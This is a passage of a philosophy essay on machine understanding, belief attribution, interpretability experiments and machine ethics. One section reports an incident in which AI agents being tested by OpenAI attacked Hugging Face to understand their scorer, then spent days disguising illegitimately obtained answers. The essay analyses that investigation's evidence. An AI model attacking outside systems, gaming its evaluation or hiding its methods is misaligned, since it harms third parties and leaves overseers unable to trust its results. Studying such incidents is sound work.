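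Although nobody could build Block's machine, it counts against any definition of thinking as a kind of behaviour, because a definition has to be correct for imaginary cases too. It also creates a problem for Dennett, since someone using the intentional stance could predict the machine's replies extremely well. He could accept that the machine has beliefs, or he could require that the pattern in its behaviour come from the right kind of process, in which case having beliefs would no longer depend on behaviour alone.

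The size of the list makes behaviour stronger evidence, though. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the other speaker chooses can't be looking everything up, so it must have some way of working out replies to remarks it has never encountered. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that training produces an approximation of how likely each continuation of a text is, "not a table of canned completions". But models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, so a careful tester would avoid famous questions.

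Lin also rightly warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. Reliable success with unfamiliar problems is better evidence, because it requires the system to keep track of the details of each problem. Block's machine shows that whether such a system has beliefs depends partly on how it solves the problems, but it doesn't settle whether the system has them.

### Passing for a person

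Turing based his test on a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark, with its five minutes of questions and 70% figure, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

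In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of the test with 284 participants, some of them students and the rest recruited online. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the three-party design, in which a judge chatted by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The participants played 1,023 games.

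According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A model indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, so judges chose GPT-4.5 much more often than they chose the real people. But the researchers had told both models to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38%. ELIZA scored 23%.

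The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing how it presented itself, presumably without doubling its understanding of English. The games were also short, typically about eight messages. If the judge wrote four of those, Block's programmers would need about a trillion stored replies for the fourth turn, by the same deliberately low count as before, and these would fit in a data centre. A five-minute chat is therefore much weaker evidence about how a machine works than an hour of searching questions.

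*Who are you?* describes an earlier, much larger game with a simpler design. Over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when talking to a machine.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of the text that models learn from. In May 2026 they had 36 people each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They gave the model the description of the experiment that the participants had received and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it. At the end, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were too uncertain to count. With so few games, judges with a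 moderate ability to tell the difference could easily have produced the same result.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social group, which takes more competence than critics who dismiss it as mere mimicry recognize. In a similar test among rock climbers, a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

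People can fail such tests too. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Nobody would conclude from this that they didn't understand Finnish. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time. A machine might fail a spoken test because of its voice, even if its words were sensible.

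These experiments measure whether a particular group of judges, in a set time, can tell a machine given particular instructions from a particular group of people. The results are useful, especially to anyone worried about fraud, but they don't count against Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

### What models say about themselves

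The Chinese room suggests that we can't find out whether a chatbot understands by asking it. Suppose someone outside the room asks this question in Chinese. The man inside looks up the symbols and hands back a sentence that means "Yes, of course." With a different rule book, he would hand back one that means "No, I don't understand a word." The second answer happens to be true of him, but he isn't reporting anything, because he doesn't know what he has written. In both cases the questioner learns only what is in the rule book.

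A language model's statements about itself have at least two sources that needn't involve any knowledge of its own states. One is the text it learned from, which contains many sentences in which people say they understand something. Another is the later training on human ratings, which, as Lin explains, alters the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills. If a company rewards modest disclaimers, the model will tend to deny that it understands, and if the company rewards warmth, the model may claim that it does. Training can produce denials as easily as boasts, though some people trust the denials more because a chatbot seems to have no motive for playing itself down.

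Instructions can have the same effect without further training. When Jones and Bergen asked GPT-4.5 to play a young person, it falsely presented itself as human.

People are also sometimes wrong about what they understand. But a woman who says she understands French learned to use the word "understand" among people who could correct her, and her friends can see whether she follows a French film. Everyone also agrees that human minds can understand things. For a model's report to count for as much, researchers would need evidence that the report depends on the state it describes, so that the model would have answered differently without that state.

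### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

Investigators have recently attributed beliefs and motives to software in earnest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could act by using software tools. The following month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers. They also describe what the agents believed, hoped and were interested in. This wording was deliberate, since one of the investigators also describes the subject of the inquiry as the agents'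 "behavior and motivations" in a Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

One of these attributions explains behaviour that a simpler description would not predict. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers their tasks called for, but many of them then spent days trying to make the answers look legitimate. Someone who thought of them as machines for producing correct answers would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so a mistaken belief about the scorer can explain why the agents went on, when the way it actually worked cannot.

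This kind of explanation commits the investigators to claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, then agents that already understood it should have been much less interested in Hugging Face. If they believed that the scorer would check their methods, convincing evidence that it wouldn't should have changed their plans. These claims could be false, which is partly why the attribution is more than a manner of speaking. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether the agents would have done more harmful things in different circumstances, so the attributions rest mainly on what the agents wrote and did in July.

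Much of what they wrote was chain of thought, the text that a model produces as it works towards its next action. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says that the investigators analysed this text for the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." Chain of thought is a kind of self-report, but it is better evidence than a chatbot's answer to a question about its own understanding, because investigators can compare it with what the agent did next. If an agent writes that the scorer will check its methods and then works on disguising them, it has behaved as one would expect if it believed this.

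The investigators say this evidence is uncertain. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

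The wording doesn't commit Wijk and colleagues to the view that the agents were conscious or had original intentionality. Searle could read "believed" as shorthand for "behaved as if it believed", as when a woman says that her lawn is thirsty. But she could say that the grass needs water without losing any meaning, and the investigators had no such substitute for "believed". A complete list of the agents' arithmetic would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have explained why agents that had the answers kept working. Searle could reply that the models had learned from human writing, in which people who are afraid of being caught cheating often try to hide the evidence. That might well explain where the pattern came from, but it leaves open whether anything inside the agents was about the scorer.

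## What is found inside language models

Block's list of stored conversations showed that sensible replies don't reveal how a machine produces them. Researchers can examine how a real language model produces its replies by recording every number it computes, changing some of those numbers, and letting the model continue. If the model only looked up replies, they would find little besides the stored replies. If it keeps track of something, such as the position in a game, some of its numbers should vary with the position, and changing those numbers should change what it does next.

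Searle's thought experiment can't settle whether anything in the room is about the hamburger in the story, because Searle describes the man in detail but says very little about the rule book. The book could be a list of answers, or it could require the man to keep records that change as the story unfolds. Only the records could plausibly be about the hamburger.

### When a state represents something

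Engineers call almost any list of numbers inside a network a "representation", but philosophers usually require more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form. They apply, for example, to the claim that a pattern of numbers in a network represents whether a word is a noun or a verb.

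1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about whether the word is a noun or a verb.
2. **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about a word.

Carrying information isn't enough, because things carry a lot of information that they never use. The rings of a tree, for example, carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use it.

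Harding includes the misrepresentation condition because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one of her invented examples, a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model can represent a noun as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. That may be reasonable for a quick test for representations, but a state that could never be wrong would at most indicate something, as smoke indicates fire, without being about it.

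Harding applies the conditions only to parts of a system. Cells in a woman's eye may represent an edge without her believing anything about edges. Similarly, a pattern that meets all three conditions could represent "waltzes" as a verb even if the model has no beliefs.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known test of these ideas used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

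Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model was given only lists of moves, each naming a square, with no board or rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its preferred move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. It hadn't just memorised games, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

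To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to read something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and recorded its activations.
2. They used the rules to work out whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc.
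3. They trained a probe to predict what was on each square from the activations alone.
4. They tested the probe on activations it had not seen in training.

The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, while always guessing "empty" would have misclassified about 47%. A probe of the same kind misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained copy of the network. A probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, but since it did much worse with the untrained copy, training must have made the board easier to read from the network.

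By Dretske's definition, a pattern that is sometimes wrong carries no information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses this network as a case study, points out that other definitions of information might allow for error.

### Changing the board

The probe's success satisfied only the information condition. To test whether the network used the information, Li and colleagues changed its activations partway through a calculation. For example, if there was a white disc on square E6, they adjusted the activations until the probe read a black disc there, then let the network finish. A black disc on E6 makes different moves legal, so the network should predict different moves if it uses this information.

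They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had made no difference.

They also tried 1,000 altered positions that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A list of stored games would not help here, because it would have no entry for these positions. This is the clearest evidence that the network was not working the way Block's machine does.

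The misrepresentation condition is harder to assess. After the change, the network predicts moves that would be illegal in the game it was given, which looks like a mistake about E6, but the experimenters caused it. The probe's ordinary errors might be more revealing, if researchers checked whether the network's next moves fit the real board or the board decoded by the probe. Moves that fit the decoded board would mean the network had misrepresented a disc, while moves that fit the real board would mean the probe was wrong.

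Later work corrected part of the original account. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated way, because a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simple linear code in the same network by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were based on the wrong description of the board, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also supports the view that such models learn the structure of the game.

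### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can predict very well without representing what its designers expected. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's laws, which they had used to generate the data.

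The researchers tested the network on a new task instead of reading its activations. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should learn this easily, because the force follows from the masses and the distance between the bodies. Its predictions were poor, and the formula they found to fit those predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's. They also tried five different samples of solar systems, and each gave a different formula, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

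Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave boards arbitrary labels, trained a network on a few of them, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network used in language models) scored 0.703 after being trained to predict Othello moves and 0.708 without that training. Other kinds of network improved with training, but none came close to a perfect score. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

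This is consistent with the earlier experiment. Li and colleagues showed that information about the board affected which moves the network predicted, but not that the network would use that information for anything else. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network keeps enough information about the board to find legal moves, and relies on separate rules of thumb rather than one general model of the game.

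For the planets, the results depended heavily on the set-up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels were close together in space. They gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

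| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

The network given a long history of positions seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler did, while the one given only two positions computed something very close to Newton's force. The network with the longer history made better predictions, even though it was further from Newton's method. Liu and colleagues relied on probes here, which give better evidence that the networks contained this information than that they used it.

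A network's failure to learn the expected laws doesn't show that its states are about nothing. Kepler didn't know Newton's laws, but his thoughts were still about planets. Someone who knows twenty routes across Paris but can't draw a map of it still has beliefs about Paris. Vafa and colleagues' result counts against the claim that good prediction proves a deep understanding of a subject, which requires more than having states that are about it.

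### Spiders, ants and rhymes

The Othello and planet networks are small, and each was trained for a single task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports experiments done at Anthropic on Claude, the company's family of large language models. The researchers looked for patterns in a model's activations that the model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to print that word, immediately or later. They could then read any set of activations as a list of words, including words the model never printed.

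When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found the pattern for it in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. The replacement produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on two models and 54% on a smaller one. Replacing the animal took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did. This suggests that the model first identified an animal and then worked out how many legs it has, rather than that the pattern for "ant" simply contained a little of the pattern for "6".

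The same method gave evidence of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model's next line ended with "the coming fight." The pattern for "fight" was already present at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light", the model wrote "morning light". This changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one, although it produces only one piece of text at a time.

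A belief about France should help answer many different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped one country for another inside the model and asked about its capital, language and continent. In the best cases, a single swap changed all the answers to suit the new country. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Number swaps worked especially poorly. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may not find the patterns it uses for them.

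Another result makes it harder to say what a model takes to be true. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model labeled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. People can show a similar inconsistency, as when a woman who has moved her kitchen clock tells a visitor where it is now but keeps glancing at the old spot.

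### What a model reports about its own states

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe. They asked a model to think of a sport and name it, and it named soccer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it named rugby, so its answer depended on the state they had changed. However, they read that state just before the model answered, so the result doesn't show that the model had chosen soccer as soon as they asked it to think of a sport. Shanahan's guessing game gives a reason to doubt that a model always chooses that early.

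In another experiment, researchers told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, it reported lightning and didn't mention it elsewhere in its reply. Such reports matched the added concept in most trials.

But the model could also produce a report of an implanted thought when there wasn't one. When the researchers implanted nothing and started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the word it was most likely to produce for that thought was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" had been present in its activations while it processed the question, so the word matched something in the model, but the claim that the thought had been implanted was false and came from the researchers.

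Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of a model's information about a concept has little effect on what the model can report. They split the pattern for each concept into a small part, which they could express with their word patterns, and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe that reads the remainder might therefore identify the concept accurately but give us almost no information about what the model would say.

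When the researchers suppressed the most active word patterns, the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of how an imaginary person felt on opening a letter. The suppressed patterns seem to help the model write about experience in general, so the result isn't evidence that the model was observing experiences of its own.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Anthropic invited outside comments on the work. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is one of these, by Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the research. They discussed the work with one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve a paper, but it isn't an independent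 replication of the experiments.

### Looking for beliefs

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method lists concepts without showing how the model connects them. So a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't amount to a belief that spiders have eight legs. Similarly, the words "dog", "man" and "bite" could come from a belief that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog.

Other researchers have looked for whole beliefs by training probes to tell true sentences from false ones. They reason that if a model has a state that marks a sentence as true, a probe should find it even when the model prints something else. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested whether such probes had found truth by training them on plain statements and trying them on statements containing "not". The probes did well on the plain statements but badly on the negated ones.

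Suppose a probe is trained on the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and the false sentence "Paris is the capital of Spain". It could classify both correctly by detecting how strongly the model associates the words with one another. The probe would then classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because it contains the same strongly associated words.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that a belief-like state would have to meet, at least to some degree:

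- **Accuracy:** it is usually right about things the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, from geography to chemistry.
- **Use:** it guides what the model does.

Their accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information condition, and their use condition is close to hers. They consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes. It is sensible to treat these standards as matters of degree, since most people hold some conflicting beliefs and few would meet the standards perfectly.

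Later results were more encouraging. Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that they could make models treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by shifting their activations along a direction that a probe had found, which is evidence that the models use that direction. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found one direction that separated true from false statements whether or not they were negated, and another along which true and false statements swapped sides when they contained "not". A probe trained only on statements without negation mixes the two directions, which would explain why the earlier probes failed.

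These findings make it more plausible that some models have a state that tracks truth across simple statements. But truth is hard to separate from popularity, because most true sentences in a test are also ones that people often write, and most false ones aren't. A better test would include popular mistakes, such as the imagined one about Napoleon's birthplace, and check whether the state tracked the facts or the mistakes. Even if it tracked the facts, the model might have learned only that careful writers reject those mistakes. The most direct evidence that a model uses such a state would come from agents. If altering the state that marks "the file exists" as true made an agent look elsewhere instead of trying to open the file, the state would be doing much of what a belief does.

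### Who supplies the interpretation

Searle would probably say that the researchers supplied the meaning. Li and colleagues decided that a pattern stood for a white disc on E6, and Gurnee and colleagues interpreted their patterns using a list of English words. On his view, the machine only processes numbers. The man in the Chinese room could carry out the swap himself, replacing one row of figures with another and handing back the symbol for six, without learning that the question was about an ant.

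The obvious reply is that the swap changes the answer no matter who interprets it. If a chip fault had altered the same numbers with nobody watching, the Othello network would still have predicted different moves. The researchers also couldn't have chosen any label they liked. If they had called the spider pattern "Tuesday", they would have had no reason to expect the answer to change from eight legs to six. This is a good answer to the objection that people could read anything into the numbers, as Searle thought they could interpret a wall as running WordStar.

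It doesn't fully answer him, though, because more than one reading can fit. Apart from who starts, black and white play by the same rules in Othello, so someone could swap the two colours in every reading of the network. Someone could also invent a war game with 64 provinces in which surrounded armies change sides, and the network would predict its moves equally well. Interventions show that the network keeps track of something with the structure of an Othello board, but not why that structure represents a board rather than a war. The training doesn't connect the network to real discs either, because a program generated the games.

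A state's history might settle what it is about, as causal and functional theories claim. The spider pattern, for example, came from text by people who had seen spiders. But experiments on the activations can't reveal that history, because the faulty disk that matched a trained model by accident would give the same results for every probe and swap. Horgan would also want evidence that the model was conscious, however many swaps succeeded.

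In comparable experiments on animals, neuroscientists have stimulated cells in a monkey's visual cortex and made the monkey more likely to judge that a cloud of dots is moving in a particular direction. Nobody thinks a scientist has to label the cells for the monkey's perception to be about the dots. But everyone already believed that the monkey could see, so the purpose of the experiment was to find out which cells were involved. Researchers can find the patterns involved in a language model's answer about spiders and still disagree about whether the model has any thoughts about spiders.

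## Moor's reply: machine ethics without settling the question

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), Moor argued that computer scientists and engineers already practise some form of machine ethics or soon will, knowingly or not, so they need to examine what it could be. A bank, for example, has to decide how its cash machines will treat customers even if philosophers never agree about whether machines have beliefs.

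Moor's paper is about machine ethics. He had discussed the Chinese room much earlier, in *The pseudorealization fallacy and the Chinese room argument* (Moor, 1988). There he called Searle's argument "dead right and dead wrong", meaning that it was right about a mistaken conception of AI but wrong about a correct one. His case for machine ethics doesn't rely on that verdict, and someone who thinks Searle was simply right can accept most of it.

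### Four kinds of ethical agent

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to a reprint of Moor's paper, explain that he first counts ordinary computers as "normative agents". People design them for a purpose, such as proving theorems or keeping an aeroplane on course, and can judge how well they serve it. This standard is weaker than an ethical one, because a theorem prover that makes mistakes is a bad theorem prover but hasn't wronged anyone.

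He then distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this. His examples include the robot jockeys that have replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, adds that even a watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. He also imagines a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It works well through the 1990s, then treats 2001 as earlier than 1999 and does harm. Like the vending machine in Panama, the program goes from being right to being wrong without any internal change.

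An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine checks that the customer has enough money and pays out the right amount, and a warning device alerts a pilot when the ground is close. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. Machines can also have built-in vices, as when a home computer has a virus that makes it send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in many situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor compares it with a chess program, which represents the board and calculates a good move. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements about a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

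Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction with a shopkeeper who does what morality requires by never overcharging anyone, but does it because honesty is good for business. A cash machine that pays out the right amount lacks even that business motive.

Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, warns that the gaps between the four kinds of agent are unequal. The step from impact agents to implicit ones is fairly small and the step from implicit to explicit ones is much bigger, but he sees a "huge gulf" before full agents, because they would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. That may understate the difficulty. If Searle is right, a machine could be as intelligent as any human being and still have no intentionality, so making it more intelligent would not make it a full agent.

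### The bright line

Many people believe that a bright line separates full ethical agents from everything else. Moor finds two arguments for this:

1. Only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all.
2. No machine can be a full ethical agent, because no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

If both were right, no machine could be an ethical agent of any kind. Moor thinks that neither rules out machine ethics.

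Moor replies to the first argument that the weaker kinds are worth recognising. Robots made a great difference to the boys in Qatar by taking their place, and whoever designs a collision warning has to decide what to protect and when. People need to assess such machines ethically, even though the machines fall far short of a human adult.

Moor regards the second argument as unproven. He doesn't predict that any machine will have all three features, and in 2007 he wrote that robots were unlikely to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, "if at all". He argues that work on machine ethics can go ahead without settling this. Searle, who counts people as machines, would accept only the narrower claim that no machine has intentionality solely because of its program. But that claim concerns only full ethical agents, and is no objection to building software that applies ethical principles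 well.

Moor recommends explicit agents as the main goal. They are sophisticated enough to be interesting and useful, "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist."

Moor grants, for the sake of argument, that robots have no free will, and he doesn't claim that explicit agents are conscious. If they aren't full agents, he says, they have no rights, and people can repair them when they go wrong. They are responsible for what they do only in the sense of having caused it. He also doesn't think a competent machine should always make the decision. A robot might be very good at choosing a woman's next meal, but she would probably still want to choose it herself. But the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so badly organised that Moor thinks a robot might one day distribute aid more fairly.

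### Whether ethics is like chess

In the 2007 essay, Moor considers the reasons people think robots couldn't do ethics. The first is that robots aren't conscious. He replies that a chess program isn't conscious either, but it can play chess because it gets the information it needs and processes it well enough to make good moves. His reply about free will is similar. Free will is commonly thought necessary for people to overcome temptation and selfishness, but he says engineers could build a robot without those weaknesses, more like an angel than a human being.

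The comparison with chess works for some of what people want from ethics. If a woman returns a wallet she found, the owner gets his money back whatever her reasons were, just as a good chess move is good whoever makes it. But people also judge her by her reasons, and they will think less of her if she returned the wallet only because she saw a camera. They don't judge a chess move by the player's motives. Moor's reply therefore shows that a machine could give people the results of good ethical decisions, but not that it would deserve any credit for them.

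Moor's phrase "acting from ethics" also remains unclear. He relies on Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a robot will do from its beliefs about ethical principles, its grasp of the facts and its desire to do the right thing. But Moor allows that people can take this stance purely as a tool, as when they say that a word processor believes they should spell a word differently. He even says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. If acting as if it had principles is enough, acting from ethics seems to be only a more flexible way of acting according to ethics.

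Moor could make the distinction firmer without bringing back original intentionality. He could require that an internal state of the machine stand for the principle and guide the machine's behavior, so that the machine would have acted differently without it. Researchers could test for this by changing the state, as they did with the Othello network. A cash machine would fail, because nothing in it corresponds to fairness. The test wouldn't settle whether a state that passed was about fairness in its own right, but Moor doesn't need the answer.

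His own proposal for testing robots has aged less well. He would compare a robot's decisions with human ones or, better, ask the robot to justify its own. Since people disagree about ethics, he thought that good justifications would be the most convincing evidence of competence. Such justifications are now much easier to produce, because language models learned from text that contains many ethical arguments. A model can therefore give a persuasive justification that had no part in its decision. Researchers could test for this by leaving out the fact that the justification mentions and seeing whether the decision changes.

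Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense. A robot that doesn't know that people get embarrassed, or that medicines go out of date, will miss things that matter. Language models know many facts like these, so the objection is much weaker than in 2007, although they still make mistakes a sensible person wouldn't. Moor worried less about robots not sharing people's feelings, because he thought engineers might compensate by giving them a theory of human needs and of the behaviour that reveals them. That suggestion also seems less far-fetched now.

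### Agents or components

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, accepts the first bright-line argument and rejects the second. He argues that Moor's weaker agents aren't agents, because they only model moral behaviour or are things people can use in morally charged ways. He allows that machines could be moral, but only if they were full moral agents.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Moor and Wandmacher could agree on every fact about a cash machine, including what its designers owe its customers, and still disagree over whether to call it an agent. The more interesting question is whether a machine that handles ethical problems well is doing ethics or only simulating it. A computer that simulates a game of chess has played one, but a computer that simulates a flight has not flown. Moor assumes in his comparison that ethics is like chess in this respect,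 while Wandmacher treats it more like flying. In the wallet case, each seems partly right.

Deborah Johnson gives a more detailed reason for denying that computers are moral agents. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, lists five conditions that behaviour has to meet before people can judge it morally as an action:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
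2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone whom it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions. A program can turn off a life-support machine, for example, and its internal states cause it to do so. But she denies that computers have mental states, and adds that even if they did, they would have no intendings to act.

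To explain what an intending adds, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. Only John shoots. He formed an intending to act, which Johnson says came from his freedom, though she admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some programs also behave in ways that nothing fully determines in advance, but she says we have no way of knowing whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters morally.

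That may be so, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can "never" be moral agents, because if we can't tell whether a machine's freedom is like ours, we can't rule out that it is.

Johnson nevertheless says that computers have intentionality, meaning that their designers have made them to respond to inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, turns typed words into a list of pages, but it does nothing until someone uses it. This kind of intentionality is close to what Searle calls derived intentionality, though Johnson ties it to what the machine does and Searle to what its symbols mean. She thinks it makes a computer morally different from a rock. In her view, a computer is a moral entity, because how people designed it matters morally, but it is not a moral agent.

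Johnson's simplest example is a landmine. Years after a war, a child steps on it and dies. The designer is far away, the soldiers who laid it have gone home, and none of them meant to kill that child. It would still be a mistake to treat the explosion as a natural event like a rockfall, because the mine was there and ready to explode as a result of what they intended. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns better ways to break in as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. But "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," so she thinks their ignorance shows only that they took a risk.

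Johnson is right that a company shouldn't escape blame by pointing out that its program taught itself, but the program could still be an agent. A general who trains a soldier and sends him into a village is responsible for what happens there, and the soldier is an agent too. To show that the program differs from the soldier, Johnson has to rely on the program's lack of mental states and freedom, not on the fact that people made it and started it running.

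### Morality without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders drop the requirement that a moral agent have mental states. In 2004 they proposed that an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a thing meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, that is, on which of its features a description includes. Someone who sees only a learning program's chess moves sees it change the way it plays, while someone who reads its code may see one fixed procedure that adjusts some numbers. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* concludes that there can be artificial moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view Floridi and Sanders call "mind-less morality".

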